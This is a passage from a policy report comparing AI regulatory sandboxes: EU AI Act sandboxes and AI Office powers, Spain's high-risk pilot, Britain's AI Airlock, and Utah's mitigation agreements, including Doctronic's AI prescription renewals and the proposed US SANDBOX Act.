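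A company that only wants to test its product can do so outside a sandbox. Laboratory tests do not require one, and Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems if the company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may usually treat the plan as approved. This route previously covered only the listed uses, but the Omnibus extended it to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Under a new Article 60a, member states may also allow tests in fields such as cars, aircraft and machinery, if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

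The sandbox offers protection from fines, which the outside route does not, but this protection is worth least to the SMEs that have priority. For most infringements, the maximum fine for an SME is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If the Portuguese company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum is €60,000. Larger companies are subject to the higher of the two amounts, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €30 billion is €900 million. Protection from data-protection fines may matter more to the small company, because those can reach €20 million whatever the company's size. It gets that protection only if the data-protection authority actively took part in the sandbox and gave guidance.

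The best reason to join a sandbox is that the standards are late. A company cannot gain a presumption of conformity from a standard that does not yet exist, so an authority's reading of the law may be the most reliable guide. This reason will weaken as the standards appear. Admission might also impress investors, as it seems to have done in Britain, but it may impress them less if the EU's sandboxes are as open as the Commission wants, because they will be less selective.

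Free advice from several authorities at once probably makes a sandbox worth joining for a small company with an unusual product and no legal department. A large company can pay its own lawyers and run its own tests, so it needs a more specific reason to join. The legislature could make sandboxes more attractive by adding a presumption of conformity, but a finding from a short trial would then carry legal weight on the open market, where the product may have very different users.

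### Could firms choose the mildest authority?

Providers have some choice over which authority's sandbox to apply to. Any provider within the scope of the Act should be able to apply if it meets the conditions, and an SME needs only an office or branch in the EU to qualify for priority. Under Article 58, participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. A company might therefore choose the authority with the least demanding review, then use its exit report in other member states. Ahern sees a risk in the different approaches member states were taking as they prepared their sandboxes.

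The implementing regulation is supposed to limit such differences. All authorities use the same selection criteria, and any extra ones must be reasonable and proportionate. Authorities should also use templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, and may depart from them only where strictly necessary. As amended by the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* also lets the Commission make common rules on the governance of the sandboxes, including the role of data-protection authorities and coordination between countries.

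These rules standardize applications and reports, but they are less able to ensure that authorities give equally demanding advice. One authority might ask the Portuguese company to test its tool on five groups of applicants, while another using the same template accepts two. The Board could notice the difference by comparing exit reports, but it too needs the company's agreement to see them. It also receives the authorities' annual reports, but these may not contain enough detail about a single project.

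The limited legal effect of an exit report gives better protection. If the Portuguese company went to a lenient authority abroad and then sold its tool in Germany, the German authorities would have to consider the report favourably, but they could still investigate the tool and order changes. The company would gain little from lenient advice that left it unprepared for this. A presumption of conformity would make it much more rewarding to choose a lenient authority, so offering firms more to attract them would make the second problem worse.

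The protection from fines is a weaker point, because a company that followed lenient guidance in good faith could claim it in other countries too, at least for what it did in the sandbox. It is too early to tell how many firms would choose an authority for this reason. Some may prefer a demanding authority whose reports hospitals and investors respect, and many small firms will probably apply at home, where they know the language and the officials.

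### Why a model cannot enter on its own

For advanced AI, the most important limit is on what a sandbox can admit. The AI Act applies separately to companies that market AI systems and companies that market general-purpose AI models (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 57 opens the sandboxes to "innovative AI systems", and the Act's definition of a sandbox likewise refers to providers of AI systems.

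The American developer in the example could not ask a national sandbox to examine whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could apply with a product built on the model, such as a chatbot, but the project would deal with the duties that apply to the chatbot. These might include telling users they are talking to a machine, or meeting the high-risk requirements if the developer intends it for recruitment.

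The Portuguese company's project would not cover the model either. The authority would see how the tool ranks nurses, but the model's developer is not a participant and would not have agreed to any plan. The Omnibus does clarify what the developer must give the company. The two must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. Under this agreement, the developer may disclose known weaknesses of the model that affect recruitment, but it has no reason to look for dangers unrelated to recruitment.

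### The Union-level sandbox

The Omnibus added a provision for a sandbox that is more relevant to developers of frontier models. Article 57(3a) allows the AI Office to set one up for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). Under the Commission's original proposal, the AI Office would have operated this sandbox from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The adopted article gives no date and does not require the AI Office to open one.

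Article 75(1) covers two groups of systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or by another company in the same corporate group. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude app are examples. The second consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI assistant inside Facebook would be in this group, even if another company had trained its model.

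National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group. These exceptions include AI in regulated products, certain other high-risk systems, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Portuguese recruitment tool also stays under national supervision because the company that built it did not build the model.

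One plausible use for the Union-level sandbox is to help developers comply with the new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems made for other purposes, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The developer of a new image generator may not know which precautions are adequate. In a sandbox, the AI Office could watch the developer try to defeat its own filters and explain what further precautions the Office expected. This would resemble pre-release testing of a frontier model's safeguards, but would cover only one kind of harm in one product.

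Small companies have priority in the Union-level sandbox, as do small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. Few companies of that size train a general-purpose model and also build a product on it. Others could qualify because a very large platform uses their system, but nearly all developers of the most powerful models are much larger. The AI Office could still admit these larger developers after the priority applicants, if it had staff to spare.

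The AI Office would oversee participants in the sandbox and could also investigate them. The Omnibus gave it powers to inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, make their commitments binding and impose fines. A developer might hesitate to discuss a doubtful feature with officials who may later investigate it. The protection from fines reduces this concern for conduct within the plan, but the law contains no general rule against the Office later using what it learned.

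### The AI Office's powers over models

Outside the sandbox, the AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

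The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

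The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1755 de la Comisión* (2026) sets out procedures for certain cases that the Commission handles under the Act. Under the rules for outside evaluators on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, facts relevant to conflicts of interest include shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with the developer in question or another developer in at least the twelve months before the evaluation. Evaluators must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment. These rules make biased evaluations less likely, but they may also exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, since much of that expertise comes from working for the developers.

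In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Because this inquiry concerns past events, it does not show whether the Commission can evaluate a frontier model thoroughly, or would do so before the model's release.

Article 2(8) makes an examination before release less likely because it exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model reaches the market or enters service. A developer can therefore run dangerous-capability tests on an unreleased model in its own laboratory without agreeing a plan with an authority. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, so a company cannot rely on it to try a high-risk system on actual job applicants.

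The exemption keeps ordinary research free of paperwork, but the developer still has duties on the day of release. By then, the developer of a model with systemic risk must have done enough testing to comply. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, which can happen during or even before training. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model is coming, but its powers to evaluate the model and impose fines mostly concern models already on the market. The sandboxes operate before release, but they accept only AI systems, not models, and only from volunteers. Neither the Commission's powers nor the sandboxes give a European authority a regular role in testing a frontier model before the public can use it.

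### The Council's recommendation on sandboxes in general

The EU has also begun to promote sandboxes outside the AI Act. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on sandboxes, and on 4 December the member states agreed on a text in the Council. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the text sets out minimum elements for a common European framework, asks governments to keep administrative burdens low for innovators and authorities, and calls for further EU initiatives to encourage the use of sandboxes.

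The recommendation takes a broader view of sandboxes than the AI Act does. It accepts that participants may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, whereas the AI Act's sandboxes mainly help participants comply. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. That would require authorities to report which rules caused problems in trials, and legislators to act on the reports.

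Council recommendations do not bind member states, so a government can ignore this one without penalty. An authority also cannot use it as the legal basis for exempting a company from a rule. It would still need a national or European law that allows the exemption.

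## Two trials in practice: Spain's high-risk pilot and Britain's AI Airlock

Spain began planning its AI sandbox while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, provided the legal basis and used the Council's negotiating text from a year earlier in place of the finished law. The government wanted to find out what meeting the high-risk requirements involves for a real product, then write guides for companies outside the sandbox, especially small ones. The decree was valid for at most 36 months, so it lapsed by November 2026.

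The decree made the Spanish sandbox broader than those under the AI Act. It also admitted general-purpose AI systems and foundation models, which are large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Officials would have judged a foundation model by how widely people could use it and by its effect on the economy and society, but not by whether it had dangerous capabilities. But the government chose only high-risk systems, so Spain gained no experience of supervising a standalone model.

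### The twelve systems

Spain's government received 44 applications by the deadline of 30 January 2025 and provisionally chose 12 systems that April, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). The *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reports 41 applications.

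The selectors wanted a variety of risks, company sizes and stages of development. They also considered how innovative each system was, how transparent its algorithm was, and how well the applicant had described it. A product already on sale could take part if it was undergoing substantial changes.

| Field | Systems chosen |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); processing of transcribed emergency calls (a Galician research centre) |
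| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
| Critical infrastructure | Early detection of incidents in transport (Imotion Analytics); cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution (Loradix) |
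| Machinery | An assistant that answers operators' questions about their instructions (Airbus) |
| Medical devices | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems using wearable sensors (Bit&Brain); monitoring of patients by telephone (Tucuvi) |
| In vitro diagnostics | Estimating the risk of metabolic disease from clinical and genetic data (Made of Genes) |

At least two of these products hold conversations. Tucuvi's virtual assistant, LOLA, telephones patients to check on their condition. The Airbus assistant runs on Google's Gemini model and answers questions using a chosen document of standard operating instructions. Google did not take part, so the pilot covered the assistant but not Gemini.

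### What the firms did

The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI (SEDIA), part of the ministry, ran the pilot with support from AESIA. The firms first took training on the Act's requirements and then compared their own systems with those requirements.

For this comparison, SEDIA gave them a spreadsheet for each of 12 requirements, including human oversight, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025) explains how the spreadsheets work. Each one lists practical measures for meeting the requirement. The firm rated the difficulty of each measure as high, medium or low and chose one of eight descriptions of its progress, which the spreadsheet converted into a task. A firm that had neither documented nor implemented a measure had to do both, while one that already used the measure but hadn't documented it only had to do that.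 For example, a job site that already let employers override its ranking of applicants, but had no written procedure for doing so, would have to write one.

These tasks, with deadlines and estimates of the work involved, made up the firm's adaptation plan. A firm could also propose its own measure. SEDIA then accepted or rejected it, consulting outside experts before a rejection. This gave firms a way to correct the guidance if it overlooked something software companies already did.

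The firms then carried out their plans. The decree provided for monthly meetings with SEDIA, which other authorities and the European Commission could join. The firms could also call on 40 expert advisers from universities, professional bodies and business. The advisers were unpaid, had to keep what they learned confidential, and could not take part in the pilot as providers or users. SEDIA appointed them on 10 June 2025, about two months after the start. SEDIA had to run the whole scheme with its existing resources.

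The last major step was a simulated conformity assessment. Under the decree, a firm checks its own system, its quality management and its plan for monitoring the product after sale. It sends the documents to SEDIA, and if they look satisfactory, the firm presents and defends its assessment. Otherwise, it has three months to fix the problems. SEDIA can ask for specific tests during that time, and it removes from the pilot any firm that still falls short.

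This procedure relies heavily on documents. SEDIA could request tests, but the decree did not oblige it to run any of the systems itself. AESIA's descriptions of the pilot differ on how much testing it involved. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) calls the sandbox a place to test a system under real conditions, and reports that participants examined robustness, demographic bias and error rates. The checklist manual calls it a "theoretical" test environment that concentrates on training and advice. The second description fits the decree better. A firm may well have measured its system's errors, but the pilot mainly improved how systems were documented, and a well-documented system can still have a high error rate.

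### What Spain published

In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides: two introductions, 13 technical guides on subjects from risk management to incident reporting, and a checklist tool. They are not binding and are meant to help companies until the European standards arrive. AESIA expects them to remain useful afterwards because they suggest how to meet the standards, which will mostly describe what a company must achieve. AESIA also said it would revise the guides once the Omnibus had changed the Act.

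The guides illustrate the requirements with invented systems, such as an insulin pump that sets its own dose and a tool that estimates the probability that a complaint to the police is false. Invented examples are easier to follow and protect the participants' secrets, but they do not show which requirements gave the participating firms trouble or how much work it took to meet them.

The pilot ended on 12 June 2026. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that 11 of the 12 systems had completed it by then but gives no reason for the twelfth system's departure. The ministry gave the participants diplomas but did not announce error rates, costs or other results for individual systems.

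The Spanish statement from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation describes the last of the pilot's three phases as support for compliance, while the English version, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), calls it "verification of compliance". The Spanish wording is more accurate because, under the decree, the self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox, and a medical device still had to go through its usual conformity assessment.

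More information may come from a general report, which the decree requires the government to publish with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. SEDIA also promised applicants a report of results. Firms' disclosures can appear only in anonymised form, unless a firm agrees to serve as an example. With one or two systems in each field, it may be hard to keep firms anonymous without leaving out the most useful details.

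AESIA plans further sandboxes under a Spanish AI bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026. The bill would let market surveillance authorities set them up in their own sectors. The authorities responsible for policy in those sectors and for the fundamental rights involved would have to take part.

### EUSAiR: more firms, less supervision

The EU-funded project EUSAiR (EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI) worked with many more firms than Spain did. An Italian research centre coordinated it, and universities, supercomputing centres and public bodies took part. According to the Italian technology news site Key4biz, its pilots involved more than 85 developers and suppliers in fields including health, construction, robotics, banking and public administration. Some of these developers and suppliers worked on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

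Vouched, one of the participating companies, describes three formats: advice, digital sandboxing and real-world testing. The EUSAiR organisers originally dated the pilots from October 2025 to April 2026, but the Bundesnetzagentur gave June as the end, and Vouched described pilots running from April to September.

EUSAiR presented its results in Bologna on 30 October 2026 to an audience that included representatives of 15 member states. Italy's national cybersecurity agency was a member of the consortium, but AESIA, the Bundesnetzagentur and Luxembourg's data-protection authority were only observers. A firm might therefore get good advice from the project's lawyers and engineers without learning how its own national authority would treat its product.

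Such a project can compare similar questions across countries and show future sandbox authorities which ones come up most often. It is less suited to following a single system through months of changes. The number of participants is evidence of demand for advice but does not show whether their products improved.

### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device. Such products must meet rules written for more traditional technology. The sandbox is meant to find out how AI devices fare under the current rules and where the rules may need to change, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

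The AI Airlock pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* counts 40 applications. The agency took five forward, and four completed the pilot. The second phase attracted 51 applications and admitted seven, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). That acceptance rate, about one in seven, is roughly the same as the FCA's for 2025, while Spain accepted more than one in four.

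Each pilot project went through four stages. First, the MHRA and the firm established how the technology worked and which rules applied. Second, they looked for gaps in the rules and planned the tests. Third, the firm ran its tests while the regulatory analysis continued. The fourth stage was a review, which drew findings and recommendations from the tests and the analysis.

One of the Airlock's three kinds of test, the "simulation", is a workshop in which regulators, doctors, developers and others discuss a problem. One workshop, held online on 28 February 2025, dealt with hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* lists the National Health Service (NHS) and NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, among the participants. A workshop can help people agree on what counts as a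 dangerous error, but it cannot measure how often a product makes one.

In a virtual test, the firm runs its product on past patient records with the identities removed, or on artificial data. A real-world test uses similar data and follows the same process, but takes place in a clinical setting under controlled oversight. Under the NHS definitions, neither test may affect patients' care.

The restriction protects patients and makes the Airlock's real-world tests more cautious than the FCA's trials with paying customers. It lets a firm compare its product's answer with a doctor's, but not observe whether patients recover sooner when the doctor follows the product's advice. The test also would not fully show whether busy doctors stop checking a tool that is usually right.

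### Two products from the second phase

According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, examined three regulatory problems: regulating AI diagnostic tools, expanding a device's intended use, and planning changes to a device after approval. Participating firms included Tortus, whose software drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation, and Panakeia, which analyses images of cancer tissue. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) also names Numan and Octopath.

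Intended use can determine whether a note-taking tool is a medical device. Software that only writes down and summarises a conversation may not be one. If the company adds a feature that suggests a diagnosis, the software probably becomes one, even though the underlying language model and most of the code are the same. The regulator has to decide which new features make the software a medical device and what evidence each of them needs.

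To test a tool of this kind in a virtual setting, a firm could run it on recorded or acted consultations and have doctors mark every false statement and important omission. The error rate depends on whether the doctors count sentences or notes. If 1% of sentences are false, a typical note has 30 sentences, and errors occur independently, then about 26% of notes (1 − 0.99³⁰) contain at least one false sentence. The firm could advertise the product as 99% accurate even though a quarter of its notes contained an error. Both rates also treat all errors alike, though a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong holiday date.

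With a tissue-analysis tool, the harder question may be how to handle changes after approval. A company might want to retrain its software when hospitals buy new scanners or when it obtains more images. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company and the regulator agree in advance which changes the company may make, how it must test them, and what results the new version must reach. A plan might let the company retrain the software for a new scanner without a fresh review if it still detects at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of images.

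Such a plan might have given Upstart and the CFPB an agreed way to handle the lender's new variables. But it only works for changes the company can foresee. A firm that builds on another company's language model may not know what the next version will do differently. If the firm tunes its software to the fixed set of images, good results on that set will no longer prove much.

In the second phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA helped to formulate the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the firms carried out every virtual and real-world test and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The MHRA then combined the firms' findings into its own programme report. The performance figures for each product therefore come from its manufacturer, using a method discussed with the regulator. This is better than letting the firm choose the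 method alone, because it is harder for the firm to pick a flattering question, but the firm still handles the data and decides how to treat doubtful cases.

### The National Commission and the third phase

The MHRA passed the Airlock's findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a group of clinicians, regulators and technology companies launched on 26 September 2025. The commission's task was to advise the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare, and it made 44 recommendations.

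The MHRA opened the Airlock's third phase in October 2026, after saying that the results of the first two would inform its design. The new phase could test whether some of the commission's proposals work with actual products. For example, a recommendation to rely more on monitoring after approval would depend on whether hospitals can detect a gradual fall in a product's accuracy, which a sandbox could test before the rule applied to everyone.

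### What the regulators learned and what the firms gained

Both schemes tested policy more than products. Spain used the 12 systems in its pilot to check whether its guidance was usable, to train its officials and to influence the European standards. The MHRA used the Airlock to identify changes to the rules for AI devices. The guides and recommendations are public, so anyone can judge whether they are clear and sensible.

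The firms' gains are harder to establish. The Spanish participants received free training and advice, a certificate of participation and an evaluation report, but no payment for their time. They also completed much of the documentation that the AI Act will eventually require. Because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, a recruitment company that finished the pilot in June 2026 had nearly 18 months until it had to comply, and a medical device maker had more than two years. This head start is longer than the firms expected, but they may have to redo some of the early work when the standards appear.

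Competitors can use the Spanish guides for free, which makes the pilot better value for the public but reduces the advantage of having taken part. Participants probably keep a smaller benefit, because they know how officials reacted to their own product.

The regulator helped the firms in the Airlock design tests that it would find relevant. Whether this got them to market sooner depends on how long approval would otherwise have taken.

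### How an outside evaluation could find out more

The MHRA obtained an independent evaluation of the programme and included its lessons in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*. Such an evaluation can establish whether the firms found the programme useful and whether the regulator ran it well. To find out whether the products became safer, an evaluator would need to test each one before and after the sandbox, on data the firm had never seen, and do the same for similar products that did not go through it.

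Spain could have made such a comparison with its rejected applicants. Independent assessors could have examined systems from both groups without knowing which had taken part. They would have had to allow for how SEDIA selected participants, because it chose partly on the quality of the technical description, and a firm that describes its system well has probably also tested it well. Rejected firms can also use the free guides, so a small difference between the groups might mean either that the pilot did little or that it helped both.

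Even with a perfect comparison, 11 systems would be too few to measure the pilot's effect reliably. Suppose that 9 of the 11 participating systems passed an outside assessment, against 5 of 11 similar systems that stayed out. If the pilot had made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The 11 systems also differ so much that an average would mean little. An error rate that is acceptable when matching freelancers with projects could be disastrous when sorting emergency calls.

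Countries could pool their results if their sandboxes ran the same tests on the same kinds of product. Firms would have to consent to sharing their data, including data on failures, and the authorities would have to agree on the tests before the trials began.

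## Sandboxes that suspend rules: Utah, the proposed SANDBOX Act and Britain's AI Growth Lab

In Utah, a company can ask the state to set a rule aside. Spain's pilot and the AI Airlock instead helped companies work within existing rules, and the EU's sandboxes leave the AI Act's requirements in force. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024, within the state's Department of Commerce, to study how people use AI, recommend changes to the law and run a sandbox.

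### How Utah's office works

The office is an innovation office as well as a sandbox. A company can write to it to explain what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule hinders it. Since 2026 the office can also sign a "joint interpretation agreement" with the company and the relevant agency, which settles how an existing law applies to the product without relaxing that law. Such an agreement is firmer than the FCA's informal steers because the agency that enforces the law signs it. Neither chamber cast a vote against the change on final passage, according to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills.

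Utah's sandbox works through regulatory mitigation agreements. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, such an agreement lets a company use an AI product despite a law that might prevent it. The agreement may give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, reduce its fines, or set other terms suited to the product. It must specify the safeguards, the exact relief, what the company must tell consumers, what it must report, and the limits of the trial, such as the area or the number and type of users. The office must audit the company regularly.

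To qualify, a company has to show that it has the necessary skill and money, that it can monitor and reduce the risks, that the trial is suitably small and short, and that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant relief unless the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs.

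An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can now extend it twice, for a total of up to three years. Agreements signed before the 2026 amendment allowed one extension. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

### ElizaChat and the mental-health chatbot law

The office signed its first agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat. The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement* describes the company's app as one that schools can offer to teenagers to improve their mental wellness. Utah requires a licence to provide mental-health therapy. A chatbot that talks to a teenager about stress may end up providing therapy without anyone intending it, and the company would then be breaking the law.

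The agreement left the licensing law in place and only gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct such conversations. In return, the company had to protect users' data and set up a procedure for passing severe cases to a trusted adult, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The agreement was to end by December 2025 unless the office extended it.

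No Utah law can yet be traced to the findings of a trial. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which limits what a mental-health chatbot may do with personal information and requires it to disclose that it is a chatbot. The office supported the bill, but it does not credit the ElizaChat agreement or any other in its list of laws it has supported. The agreement probably did not strongly influence the bill, since lawmakers passed it only months after ElizaChat signed and the trial had little time to produce results. Negotiating the agreement may still have helped officials see which questions a law should settle.

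### Doctronic: an AI system that renews prescriptions

Doctronic's agreement goes further by allowing the company's AI system to authorise prescription renewals itself, which Utah normally reserves for licensed professionals. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, includes a promise by the state's Division of Professional Licensing not to act against the company for these renewals, or against doctors merely for letting their names be used on them. The promise resembles a no-action letter, but the agreement also gives the company express permission. Patients keep their right to sue.

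A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient about their condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If it finds nothing unusual, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor's review. The system covers about 190 common medicines and may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

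The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company reports monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm the company learns of. The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but does not set a minimum rate.

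Doctronic's main evidence before the trial was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-authored the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another three months.

### The doctors' objections and the state's answer

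The head of the American Medical Association warned at the launch that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Critics also feared that people with addictions would manipulate the system, or that it would miss a subtle symptom. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

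The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. The doctor's approvals were a good reason not to stop the trial that week, but they did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when patients would receive medicine before a doctor had looked at the case.

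Two weeks later the office took up a related criticism, that the AI cannot see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient collected but not their blood tests or diagnoses. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office conceded that this information matters most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have. It still recommended that the company encourage, rather than require, patients to share their records or talk to a clinician. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and a strict requirement could shut many of them out. The office also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. That comparison is weaker, since an emergency refill usually covers one gap of about 30 days, while Doctronic can renew the same prescription several times.

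The memorandum also dealt with Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed that it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. These terms undercut the promise that patients could still sue, and the office proposed removing them for renewals. The office now bars sandbox companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

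The office has since made the trial stricter. It removed the sedative butalbital and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. A doctor must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before that group can move to the second phase. The medical board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

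### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, about one in fifteen of all requests, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, a mistake that takes up patients' time but is safer than renewing too readily.

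Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the doctors who judged these cases worked with Doctronic and that the sample was small. The office has started an independent review. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

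A later agreement with Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, includes a benchmark that Doctronic's lacks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short if both companies measure agreement the same way. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must also pass a patient to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

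Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. On its question-and-answer page, the office describes any continuation as a separate decision but does not say whether it has made one. The wider programme is growing. In October the state announced pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) adds that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

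The new pilots let an AI system assess a patient and recommend treatment, so the office moved from renewals to first treatments within about a year. The acne service, Nolla Health, may prescribe only creams and other topical medicines to adults, and at first two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after the state has accepted it. That could happen whenever one of these companies updates its model, though Nolla's entry is not itself an example because the service has its own agreement and review.

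### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would create a scheme like Utah's for federal rules, run by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office. Companies could apply to have a regulation waived or modified so they could test an AI product or offer it temporarily. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, notes that OSTP's director could apply too.

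The request could concern a regulation from almost any federal agency. Lawfare gives examples of what industry groups want relaxed. The Chamber of Commerce objects to requiring lenders to tell borrowers why they were refused, because some AI models are hard to explain. Other groups object to guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, and to transport rules that assume a human driver.

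OSTP would send each request to the agency responsible for the rule. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the waiver would take effect automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days, and OSTP's director could overrule a refusal. In Utah, by contrast, a waiver takes effect only after the agency signs. A waiver under the Act would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, so a company could hold one for a decade. The company would have to warn consumers of the risks, file regular reports, and report any serious harm within 72 hours.

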